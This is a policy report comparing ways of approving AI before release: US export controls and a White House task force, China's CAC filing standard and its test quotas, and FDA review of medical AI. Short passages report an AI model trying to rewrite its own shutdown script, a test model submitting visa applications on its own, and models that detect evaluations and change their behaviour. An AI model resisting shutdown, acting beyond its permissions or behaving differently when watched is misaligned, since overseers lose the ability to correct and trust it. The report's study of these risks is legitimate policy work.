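The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The article's headline credits Anthropic's work with the government. Access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*), and Fable 5 was due to reopen to the public that day after about two and a half weeks (Addington, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models*).

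Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reports that the department never explained the controls, even to Anthropic. This is hard to reconcile with Montti's account, since a company can dispute a security concern only if it knows roughly what the concern is. Perhaps officials named the problem without showing Anthropic their evidence.

#### A stop without a procedure

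The US government has no system for approving the release of an AI model, but Fable 5 shows that it can reverse a release. The order was fast and effective. If officials had found that the model could help an attacker disable a power grid, speed would have mattered more than good procedure.

But the government stopped Fable 5 before reviewing it, and had published no standard for judging the model. Nobody outside could see who had assessed it, what repairs would be sufficient or how long the review might last. Even the EU's emergency power requires preliminary evidence of an infringement.

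Because officials published no reasons, outsiders also cannot rule out retaliation. The administration had been arguing with Anthropic for months, and officials might have treated a friendlier company differently. A real security concern is at least as plausible, given what Mythos Preview could do. Published reasons, even with the technical details removed, would have helped outsiders tell these explanations apart.

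The known pressure on OpenAI has been less formal. The White House sent its September request about British testers to both OpenAI and Anthropic, without a legal order. OpenAI still had good reason to take the request seriously, because it had seen its competitor lose a product for two and a half weeks.

### The Clayton task force

On 29 September Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord. The heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised stronger internal security, independent safety evaluations and board oversight, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". By November his administration had not explained how it would check that the companies kept their promises.

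Five days after the meeting, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The other members he named were Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and companies.

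The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. That started a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. The force also agreed to commission a report on risk from the president's council of science advisers, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The report will cover three areas:

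- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses
- "model control and accountability"

This set of risks is wider than the executive order's. The third area could include a developer losing control of its own model during testing, which the order leaves out.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the members discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. Michael will build a system for developers to warn the government early about break-ins, jailbreaks and other problems. Clayton and Cairncross will run a working group on the accord. When the Associated Press asked about CAISSI in November, the White House mentioned the force and the commissioned report but no recommendations.

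The force has nevertheless threatened the companies. After its first case, which concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, its leaders warned developers that late notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." They announced no penalty, but the government already has some powers it could use. The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, so it might bring a case against a company that broke a public promise about safety. The Commerce Department also has powers it can use, as Fable 5 showed.

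Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, expects Clayton to let the companies set up an industry body to write safety standards, with the government advising. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, he warns that nobody will trust the six companies if they alone define safety and judge whether they have achieved it.

### Whether testing should be compulsory

Critics quoted by Lennett attacked the executive order from both sides. Senator Bernie Sanders called it "voluntary" and said it did "almost nothing to protect Americans." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought it went too far. He said the order was not really voluntary and predicted that officials would use such orders to control other aspects of AI, perhaps including what models may output.

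A voluntary system covers only the developers that choose to join. The five with announced agreements are among the most important, but any of them might reconsider if a test threatened a profitable launch. Developers with the least to hide are probably the most willing to take part. Under a compulsory system, the government would be warned of a dangerous model made by any developer above the threshold, and developers would have more reason to deal with problems before testers found them. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* acknowledges these benefits but opposes compulsory government tests.

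The Fable 5 case adds another reason for legislation, one that developers themselves might accept. The government has already shown that it will stop a model when it is worried enough. A law could at least set out in advance what the government may object to, how quickly it must decide and where companies can appeal. Anthropic would probably have been better off with such a procedure in June.

The main argument for keeping tests voluntary is speed. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* warns that compulsory tests would slow American developers while foreign competitors carried on. The British institute estimates that the best Chinese open-weight models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, so a month's wait would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead. The delay would be shorter if the government tested a model while the developer was doing its own checks. The leading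 developers already run many of the experiments that make approval regulation expensive.

The same article also warns of regulatory capture. Large companies could help write tests that their open-source competitors would struggle to pass, so the article favours tests that emerge from the market. The risk is real, but secrecy has created a similar problem under the voluntary framework, because the large companies have seen the rules and many smaller ones have not. A law with public criteria might treat small developers more fairly.

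A harder objection to answer is that compulsory testing would give politicians more power over companies they dislike. If the June order was partly retaliation, a licensing law would have let the same officials block Fable 5 before anyone used it. Carpenter and Ezell's doubts about applying the drug model to AI also count against full licensing.

A narrower law could meet some of these objections. It could require developers to give a government agency access to a model for a fixed period before release, then let them release it unless the agency objected in writing. The agency could object only on published grounds, and a court could review its decision quickly, in private if the evidence was secret. The government could then stop a release without making every developer wait for permission.

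Congress would still have to decide which agency should hold that power. CAISI has the agreements with developers, but it has no permanent director and its staff now report informally to the White House. The NSA has far more expertise in cyberattacks, but it has an interest in learning about software weaknesses it could use for spying.

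## China: security assessment and registration before public launch

A company that wants to open a chatbot to the public in mainland China first has to satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator and also an office of the Communist Party. The company tests its model, officials test it again, and the company waits for a filing number. This comes closer to compulsory approval of general-purpose AI than anything in the EU, Britain or the United States. But the tests mostly concern the content a chatbot produces, and a developer can publish a model's weights without these tests.

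### Which services must file

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In practice, this requirement applies to most public chatbots.

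Organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt, so a university can experiment with a model or a bank can give one to its staff. The CV-ranking tool that needs a conformity assessment in the EU would probably need no filing in China if its maker sold it only to employers, because applicants never use it. Other laws, such as the personal information law, would still apply.

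Services built on another company's filed model go through a lighter procedure. According to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide by AppInChina, which sells help with such applications, providers must file for models they developed, fine-tuned or run themselves. An app that directly calls a filed model only needs registration with the local CAC office. A travel company that connects its app to DeepSeek's hosted model would therefore register the app. If it downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on its own servers for the public, it would have to file.

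China still has no single AI law, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, but the government has added rules alongside the 2023 measures. Since September 2025, providers have had to follow a mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated content. Separate rules have applied since 15 July 2026 to services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. These rules ban virtual partners for minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Companion services must also undergo a security assessment once they reach certain thresholds, such as one million registered users, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*.

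The filing system also covers AI that runs on the user's own device. The CAC announced the first seven such services for phones in July 2026, and Apple's AI service completed filing for tablets and laptops in November.

### From self-assessment to filing number

The provider may do the security assessment itself or commission an outside firm. The provider then applies to the CAC office in its province, submitting the assessment report, its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling training data. The provincial office reviews these documents and tests the model with its own questions. If satisfied, it passes the application to the national CAC, which can test the model again.

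A provider that succeeds gets a filing number, which it must show to users with the model's name. If it fails, it can correct the problems and try again. The CAC publishes lists of services that completed filing but not of those that failed or gave up, so outsiders can't calculate how often officials refuse.

The filing procedure works much like a licence, although the 2023 measures do not call it one and "filing" normally means notifying an authority. Officials can take down an unfiled service, which is most likely, according to Chambers, if the service has many users or generates illegal content. App stores must check that a service complies before they list it, so a provider without a filing number also has trouble reaching customers.

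Enforcement covers much more than failure to file. In the first phase of a campaign against misuse of AI, authorities dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal content, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly bulletin, *人工智能月刊* (2026). The product total doesn't separate unfiled products from those that broke other rules. But it is more than six times the number of services that have ever completed filing, so a large part of the market evidently reaches users without passing the checks first.

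### The national standard

Assessors work from the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally only recommended, but its stated purpose includes supporting filing and registration, so applicants have little reason to ignore it. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, whose own services are assessed against the standard, helped draft it alongside government institutes and universities.

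The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- violations of "socialist core values" (eight risks, including subversion of state power, harm to the national image, terrorism and pornography)
- discrimination (nine risks, including by gender, age, ethnicity and health)
- commercial violations (five risks, including infringement of copyright and disclosure of trade secrets)
- violations of other people's rights (seven risks, including harm to health, defamation and invasion of privacy)
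- content too inaccurate or unreliable for sensitive uses such as medical information and psychological counselling (two risks)

The provider must write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for every other risk. The provider must update this question bank at least once a month. It must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords for screening content and update it weekly.

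Two more banks, of at least 500 questions each, test when the model refuses to answer. One contains questions it should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A provider therefore can't pass by making its model refuse everything political, and has to train it to discuss these subjects in a way that officials accept.

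The standard also regulates the training data. Before collecting data from a website or other source, the provider must check a sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It must then filter everything it has collected and test the result.

### What a passing chatbot looks like

Suppose a company has trained a Chinese-language text chatbot on 50 million documents. It uses the smallest samples that the standard allows.

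| Test | Sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 documents | at least 96% acceptable | 160 |
| Training data, checked by software | 5 million documents (10%) | at least 98% acceptable | 100,000 |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | at least 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | at least 90% acceptable | 100 |
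| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | at most 5% refused | 15 refused |

The chatbot can therefore give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. But the standard applies the 90% threshold to the model's raw output, and the finished service also has keyword filters and human monitors, which should catch some of the remaining failures.

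A bigger weakness is that the pass mark applies to all the questions together and not to each risk. If the company's bank of 2,000 has the minimum of 50 questions on gender discrimination, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A chatbot that fails all 25 and answers everything else well scores 97.5%. It could fail every question on four such risks and still reach 90%. The bank needs only 20 questions on harm to someone's physical or mental health, so failing all of those would lower the chatbot's score by about one percentage point. Officials might notice such a pattern in their own tests, but the published pass mark would not oblige them to refuse the service.

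The company also wrote the questions itself, and a model can do well on a fixed set of questions without being safe in ordinary use.

The standard requires providers to repeat the safety assessment in-house after an important update to a model. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 recorded a change to only one filed service. Providers must have updated far more models than that in those two months, so most updates probably never go back to the national regulator.

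### How many services, and how long it takes

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had completed registration by 31 October 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* records totals of 302 and 105 at the end of 2024. Providers completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, already more than the 446 that MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports for the whole of 2025.

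The best evidence on waiting times comes from Beijing, which accounts for about a quarter of all filings. Officials there announced in February 2026 that one-to-one guidance for applicants had cut the average wait to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The officials were describing their own performance, and applicants in provinces with less experience may wait longer. Some companies may also have waited much longer than the average, and it is unclear whether the two months include the time applicants spend preparing documents.

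Even so, two months is far shorter than the year or more that an EU medical device certificate commonly took in 2022. China has completed well over a thousand filings, which is good evidence that a government can check large numbers of AI services before launch without halting the market. It is weaker evidence that the checks are thorough, because officials who have to clear more than 60 services a month probably can't study each one the way the British institute studies a frontier model.

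### The risks the tests leave out

The standard's 31 risks do not include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or a model escaping its developer's control. A question about making explosives might appear under terrorism, but the standard has no test that measures how much a model would help an expert attacker. It does require providers to look for security flaws in their software and back doors in the model, but these checks protect the service from attackers and don't protect other people from harm caused by the model.

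The February 2024 document that preceded the standard did mention such dangers. As reproduced in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, it advised providers to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself, or help with malware or biological or chemical weapons. The scope section of the 2025 standard no longer includes this advice.

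In September 2026 the CAC warned about loss of control and about AI's use in biology, and the committee behind the 2025 standard released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, according to *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety. The framework is guidance, and a provider doesn't need to pass a test based on it to get a filing number. The same month, the minister of state security listed six main risks of AI, including one to the security of the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*).

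A chatbot could give acceptable answers to all 2,000 questions in a question bank and still try to interfere with its own shutdown when used as an agent. In a recent test, Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Testers can only discover this behaviour by giving the model a task and the means to interfere with its shutdown.

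On 3 December, about a week after that result, DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risk. The company will now decide separately whether to host a model and whether to release its weights. It will compare each candidate for open release with the strongest downloadable model and leading closed ones. Separate decisions make sense because the safeguards that brought the rate down to 12% protect only the hosted service. But DeepSeek sets the criteria and makes the decision itself, much like a developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice.

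### Open-weight releases

The 2023 measures regulate services, so a company that only publishes model weights for download falls largely outside them. Anyone who uses those weights to run a public chatbot in China has to file the chatbot with the regulator. This requirement does not protect a user in Brazil who downloads the same model, or the target of an attacker in China who runs it privately.

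The government could stop open-weight releases. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, since they let the developers publish all three. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds, because the state already monitors the platforms anyone would need to reach a large audience. He thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to prompt a crackdown.

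In July 2026, officials discussed limits on overseas access to the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). A proposal on 16 October would place export controls on 23 AI technologies, excluding any already public through open-source release or academic papers, according to China's Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer or license the listed technologies abroad.

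The ministry cited misuse and loss of control among its reasons, and it proposes to ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI. According to CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), it promises automatic licences for open-source releases, issued almost as soon as a company applies. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October.

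The interim registration form covers the exporter, the product, the recipient, the purpose and the price. There is no mention of safety tests in the announcement. Registration therefore gives the government a chance to notice a release and intervene, but little evidence for judging whether the model is dangerous. In the Straits Times opinion piece *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing wants to show it can shut off the supply of open models, without doing so now.

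### Approval system or censorship

Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, argued in *Time* magazine in 2025 that China takes AI safety seriously, citing its compulsory assessments before launch and its removal of non-compliant products. For public chatbots, the filing system counts as approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's sense because it combines compulsory tests with a veto. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Tse describes Chinese developers as more concerned with practical applications than with AI that improves itself, which may help explain the choice of tests.

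Other analysts see mainly censorship. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* and wrote in its introduction that the draft mostly aimed to prevent content the Communist Party finds objectionable. The centre's examples included criticism of the Party's monopoly on power, as well as bullying, hate speech and defamation, which many other governments also restrict. Webster likewise considers China's rules for hosted services unusually well developed, especially for political censorship and monitoring.

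The two views are compatible, since the first concerns the procedure and the second its purpose. The office that keeps a chatbot from defaming someone or giving false medical advice also keeps it from criticising the government. Users get some real protection from the rules on personal data, discrimination and minors, but lose access to political information under the same test.

The procedure's purpose may also help explain why it works. Chinese officials have decades of experience deciding which content to forbid and can write thousands of questions about it, so for content they largely meet Carpenter and Ezell's condition that a regulator must know what tends to go wrong. They have no comparable experience with AI agents that resist being shut down. The government could require tests for such behaviour before issuing a filing number, but it would first need tests good enough to justify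 a refusal, and it would have to apply them to published weights as well as hosted services.

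## Medical AI at the US Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed medical devices before sale since 1976 and authorised its first AI device in 1995. Its public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries on 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, an AI consultancy. About three quarters of these devices work with X-rays, scans and other medical images.

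In the United States, the FDA itself decides whether to authorise medical AI products, whereas in the EU private notified bodies assess them. A maker may not sell a device that needs authorisation until the FDA grants it. The FDA's power over a product depends on what the maker intends it for. A program sold to find tumours is a medical device, while a general chatbot that people happen to ask about their symptoms usually isn't.

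### Three routes to market

The lowest-risk devices, such as tongue depressors, mostly need no review. The others take one of three routes, which FDA's *FY 2025 MDUFA Financial Report* defines. (MDUFA is the law under which device makers pay the agency fees.)

The most common route is clearance, also called 510(k) after a section of the law. The maker has to show, usually with laboratory tests and existing patient data, that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* that the predicate may itself have reached the market without rigorous clinical testing, so small added risks can build up from one generation of devices to the next. A third of cleared AI devices descend from devices that contained no AI.

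The second route, De Novo classification, is for a new type of device that has no predicate but poses only low or moderate risk. The maker must show that general rules, plus any special ones the FDA sets for that type, are enough to make it reasonably safe and effective. In 2018 the FDA used this route for the software now called LumineticsCore, which checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes without needing a doctor to interpret them. Its maker had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. Once the FDA has classified a new type, later makers can use the first device as their predicate.

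Full approval, called premarket approval, is for the highest-risk devices. The maker must provide scientific evidence, normally including clinical trials, that the device itself is safe and effective.

By the end of 2025, 1,376 of 1,430 AI devices (96%) had gone through clearance, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. In an earlier group of 691 devices, Lin and colleagues counted 668 clearances, 20 De Novo classifications and three full approvals. Clearance is the usual route for devices of all kinds, not only AI. By Emergo by UL's count, it accounted for 3,238 of the roughly 3,300 new devices that the FDA authorised through these routes in 2025.

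The FDA can block a product on any of the three routes, but only full approval requires evidence close to the experiments that drug makers must run. People who propose an "FDA for AI" usually have the drug process in mind, but the FDA puts nearly all AI products through a much lighter review.

### A mammogram program in the United States

Suppose the maker of the mammogram program from the EU example also wants to sell it to American hospitals. The FDA has already cleared programs that mark suspected tumours, so the maker picks one as its predicate.

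The maker then collects old mammograms from patients whose diagnoses are known, and measures how many cancers the program finds and how often it raises a false alarm. The maker may also ask radiologists to read the same images with and without the program. Lin and colleagues found a median sample size of 300 among the devices whose public summaries gave one. The maker sends the results to the FDA with a description of the software and the proposed instructions for use.

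FDA reviewers can ask for more data. If they accept that the program is substantially equivalent, the maker may sell it, and the FDA publishes a summary. If they don't, the maker can gather more evidence or try another route, but it can't sell the program in the meantime. For some devices, the maker can have a private reviewer accredited by the FDA examine the application first, but the FDA makes the final decision.

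#### Agreeing on updates in advance

A year later the maker wants to retrain the program on images from a new brand of scanner. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new application, but the maker can avoid this by including a predetermined change control plan in its first application. These plans are available on all three routes, according to IntuitionLabs.

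The plan sets out which changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks each could bring. For the new scanner, the plan might require the retrained program to find at least as many cancers as before on a fixed set of images, with no more false alarms. The maker can release the update without asking the FDA again only if the program passes. A feature that predicted a woman's future risk of cancer would be a new use and would need its own review.

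The EU's AI Act has a similar exception, but most providers of high-risk systems judge their own plans. In the United States, a plan takes effect only if FDA reviewers accept it. This arrangement saves time, but the reviewers still rely on the maker to run the later tests honestly.

### What the clinical studies measured

Lin and colleagues read the FDA's public summaries of all 691 AI devices it had authorised by July 2023. Nearly half of the summaries didn't report the design of any study, and 95.5% gave no demographic information about the people whose data the maker had used. Six reported a randomised trial, and three reported patient outcomes such as survival. Makers may have sent the FDA more than the summaries show, but hospitals choosing between products can't see that information.

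A later, larger count gave similar results. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched the FDA's summaries for trial registration numbers and then looked for publications from those trials. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. In 28 of these trials the main measure was accuracy or another stand-in for benefit, and in three it was an outcome patients would notice, such as death or serious illness.

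The title overstates the gap slightly, because the method misses any trial that a summary doesn't mention. Devices without a recorded trial were also not necessarily untested. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, recorded a clinical performance study for 505 of 903 devices. But most of the evidence concerns whether a device reads an image correctly. That may be enough for software that measures the size of an organ, but not for the mammogram program, which could find more tumours and still do little good if many of the extra ones would never have made anyone ill.

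### Recalls

Under US device law, a recall often means a repair, such as a software patch, and the device may stay in use. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some several times, for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these recalls.

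Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the proportion for cleared devices in general. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies, and the researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. But large companies also have more devices in use, so more people can notice a fault.

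Ren and colleagues examined 903 devices and found that makers had recalled 43 of them by August 2024. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for devices with one. The type of device explains part of this threefold difference. Makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of those that were software alone. Hardware can fail in ways that no test of an algorithm would reveal. For example, Lin and colleagues list recalls for a cracking probe handle and for grease that left marks on head scans.

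After adjusting for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical imaging machine with built-in AI had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year if it had no clinical study and a 3.7% chance if it had one. The uncertainty ranges (1.6% to 16.8% and 1.2% to 12.7%) largely overlap. Both recall studies link clinical studies to fewer recalls, but they don't establish how many recalls the FDA would prevent by requiring such studies. Makers that run them may be more careful in other ways too, and recalls count only the faults that somebody noticed.

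Lee and colleagues suggest either requiring makers to test devices on new patients before sale or granting clearances that lapse unless the maker provides confirming data. The second remedy would suit software well, because hospitals produce the necessary data as they use the software.

### Fees and deadlines

Since 2002, device makers have helped pay for the reviews. The fees below apply from October 2026 to September 2027, according to FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*. The review goals come from an unofficial guide, rapath's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA VI)*.

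| Route | Standard fee | Fee for small businesses | Review goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance | $28,653 | $7,163 | 90 days |
| De Novo classification | $191,020 | $47,755 | 150 days |
| Full approval | $636,732 | $159,183 | 180 days |

The FDA can stop its review clock while it waits for a maker to answer questions, so a review can take more calendar time than the clock counts. If the agency misses a review-time goal, the maker still has to wait for a decision.

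In the 2025 financial year, the FDA spent $410 million in fees on device reviews and about $272 million from the public budget on reviews and certain related costs. Fees therefore covered roughly 60% of the spending, which supported the equivalent of 2,048 full-time staff. The fees go into a common pool, so no reviewer's pay depends on a particular application.

The agency and the industry renegotiate the fees and goals every five years, and Congress must then pass them into law. Under the current agreement, the FDA can collect extra money if it meets certain performance goals, and it collected $17.3 million this way in 2025. In *FDA Public Meeting on MDUFA VI*, Zuckerman (2025), who runs the think tank National Center for Health Research, objected that the goals measure speed and should also cover whether patients are protected from unsafe or ineffective products. Trunzo (2025), writing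 for the device makers' association AdvaMed, replied that fees pay for thorough and predictable reviews and have never guaranteed approval.

Both can be right. The payment doesn't depend on a favourable decision, but a reviewer who needs another month to resolve a doubt has a reason not to take the extra time.

#### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The best-known test of this worry concerns drugs, which have had fees and deadlines since 1992. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for those approved just before a deadline, and the odds of a later "black-box" warning, the most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high.

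Few drugs are withdrawn, so these estimates are very uncertain, with a confidence interval for withdrawals of 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also challenged the data in a letter to the journal. The pattern could also arise because difficult drugs take longer to review and so end up close to the deadline, but then drugs approved after the deadline should have had at least as many problems. The study is a good reason to be wary of tying an assessor's income to its speed, though it can't show how large the effect would be for AI devices.

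#### Staff cuts

The Trump administration's 1 April 2025 cuts to the FDA's workforce fell heavily on personnel, IT and travel staff, according to a news item in Citeline's *FDA MDUFA III Performance, By The Numbers*. Reviewers depend on such staff to hire colleagues and keep their systems running.

Six months later the agency had met, or was on track to meet, 46 of its 48 device review goals for 2023 to 2025, according to FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*. The cuts had evidently not caused a general slowdown by then, though most of that period came before them. The figure also can't show whether reviewers had begun to examine applications less closely. The proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032 would drop the current hiring targets, under which fees fall if the agency hires too few people, and put more money into the FDA's centre for digital health.

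### An "FDA for AI"

Before the executive order of June 2026 ruled out compulsory licensing under its testing framework, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was considering letting companies release advanced models only once they had been "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug." The White House soon backed away from the idea, which people have debated for years.

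#### Whether frontier models fit

Carpenter's first doubt is that AI models are less uniform than drugs. Every packet of a drug contains the same molecule, so a regulator can pool results from thousands of patients. AI developers change their models often, and other companies can adapt them cheaply. A regulator that treated every adapted version as a new product would have too many to examine properly, but one that reviewed only the original models would miss dangerous adaptations. Carpenter's possible answer is a standard set of tests for a standard set of models, which the regulator would adapt to new variants. The FDA's update plans suggest another, in which a developer and a regulator agree in advance which changes are allowed and what tests they must pass. Neither approach would prevent outsiders from modifying a model whose weights have been published.

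Carpenter also doubts that regulators can estimate the harm from frontier AI as they do for drugs. Drug reviewers know that they should check the liver. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000 and a million people take it, they can expect about 100 cases and estimate the harm from each. To do this they need to know what can go wrong, how often and how badly. With frontier AI, he argues, the list of things that can go wrong is itself incomplete, and past incidents are a poor guide to the worst possible one. He proposes "speculative pathology", in which experts work through detailed scenarios of harm before it happens, much as armies hold war games. He adds that a regulator shouldn't impose the strictest rule merely because someone has imagined a catastrophe.

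Testers have solved part of this problem since Carpenter wrote in January 2024. Britain's institute could define and count success when it tested whether models could break into a hardened network, but loss of human control is much harder to count. Unlike a drug in a trial, recent models can also detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, according to Rost (2026) in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. Rost rates the FDA's accountability for AI devices as "strong", partly because its reviewers can still judge how narrow systems perform, but this is one analyst's judgement.

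Carpenter also asks how a regulator would know that a company had built a model or run the required tests. Even drug companies, once they have approval, are slow to do what they promised. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. One answer is that a regulator could notice companies building frontier models because training takes so much money, computing power and electricity that only a few can do it, but this works only as long as training stays expensive.

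Even so, Carpenter does not rule out requiring approval later. He suggests that governments could start with registration and incident reports and use them to learn what to test. American drug law developed in a similar way. The 1906 law gave the government no veto over new drugs. Congress required safety review in 1938, after a medicine called elixir sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred people. It added a requirement for proof of effectiveness in 1962.

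The FDA now faces a small version of the problem of assessing frontier models. As of September 2026 it had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. In a discussion paper open for comment until 19 October 2026, the FDA considered assessing such devices somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, first with benchmark tests and then by confirming their performance in clinical use. It also asked how to handle foundation models (another name for general-purpose models) and AI agents. FDA reviewers would still have an advantage over someone assessing a frontier model, because a device's maker has to state a medical purpose.

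#### Whether a gatekeeper produces evidence

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) draws on a workshop with experts on drugs and AI. The institute takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency. The report mainly argues that the FDA's power over market entry made companies find out how their drugs worked. Before the agency existed, much of the drug industry was as opaque as AI is now. Fines rarely have the same effect, because a rich company can treat them as a cost of doing business.

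The FDA controls market entry for both drugs and devices, but drug companies run large trials while most makers of AI devices don't, because clearance doesn't require them. Lin and colleagues found no reported safety assessment for 73% of cleared devices, compared with 45% of those that took the De Novo route (nine of 20, a very small group). Companies seldom produce much more evidence than the regulator requires. A government that created an approval system for AI but let each new model qualify by its similarity to the last would probably learn little.

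The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's approach suits particular applications better than the general-purpose models they are built on, since nobody can list every use of such a model in advance. For the models, it would at least require documentation, including of the training data, that assessors of the finished products can use. It also wants regulators to ask whether AI products work, as the FDA does with drugs, because regulators can't weigh risks against benefits that nobody has measured.

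#### Whether delay costs lives

Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that slow approval also causes deaths. The FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The article cites estimates that delays to beta blockers led to thousands of deaths a year. Officials get the blame when an approved drug harms someone, but nobody can name the people in the "invisible graveyard" who would have lived if a drug had arrived sooner. Delaying an AI model could do more harm than delaying a drug, because it holds up medical research, cyber defence and every other use at once.

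The incentive is real, but a fair estimate would weigh the harm that delays caused, including those deaths, against the harm that refusals prevented. For example, the FDA refused to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in other countries that had approved it.

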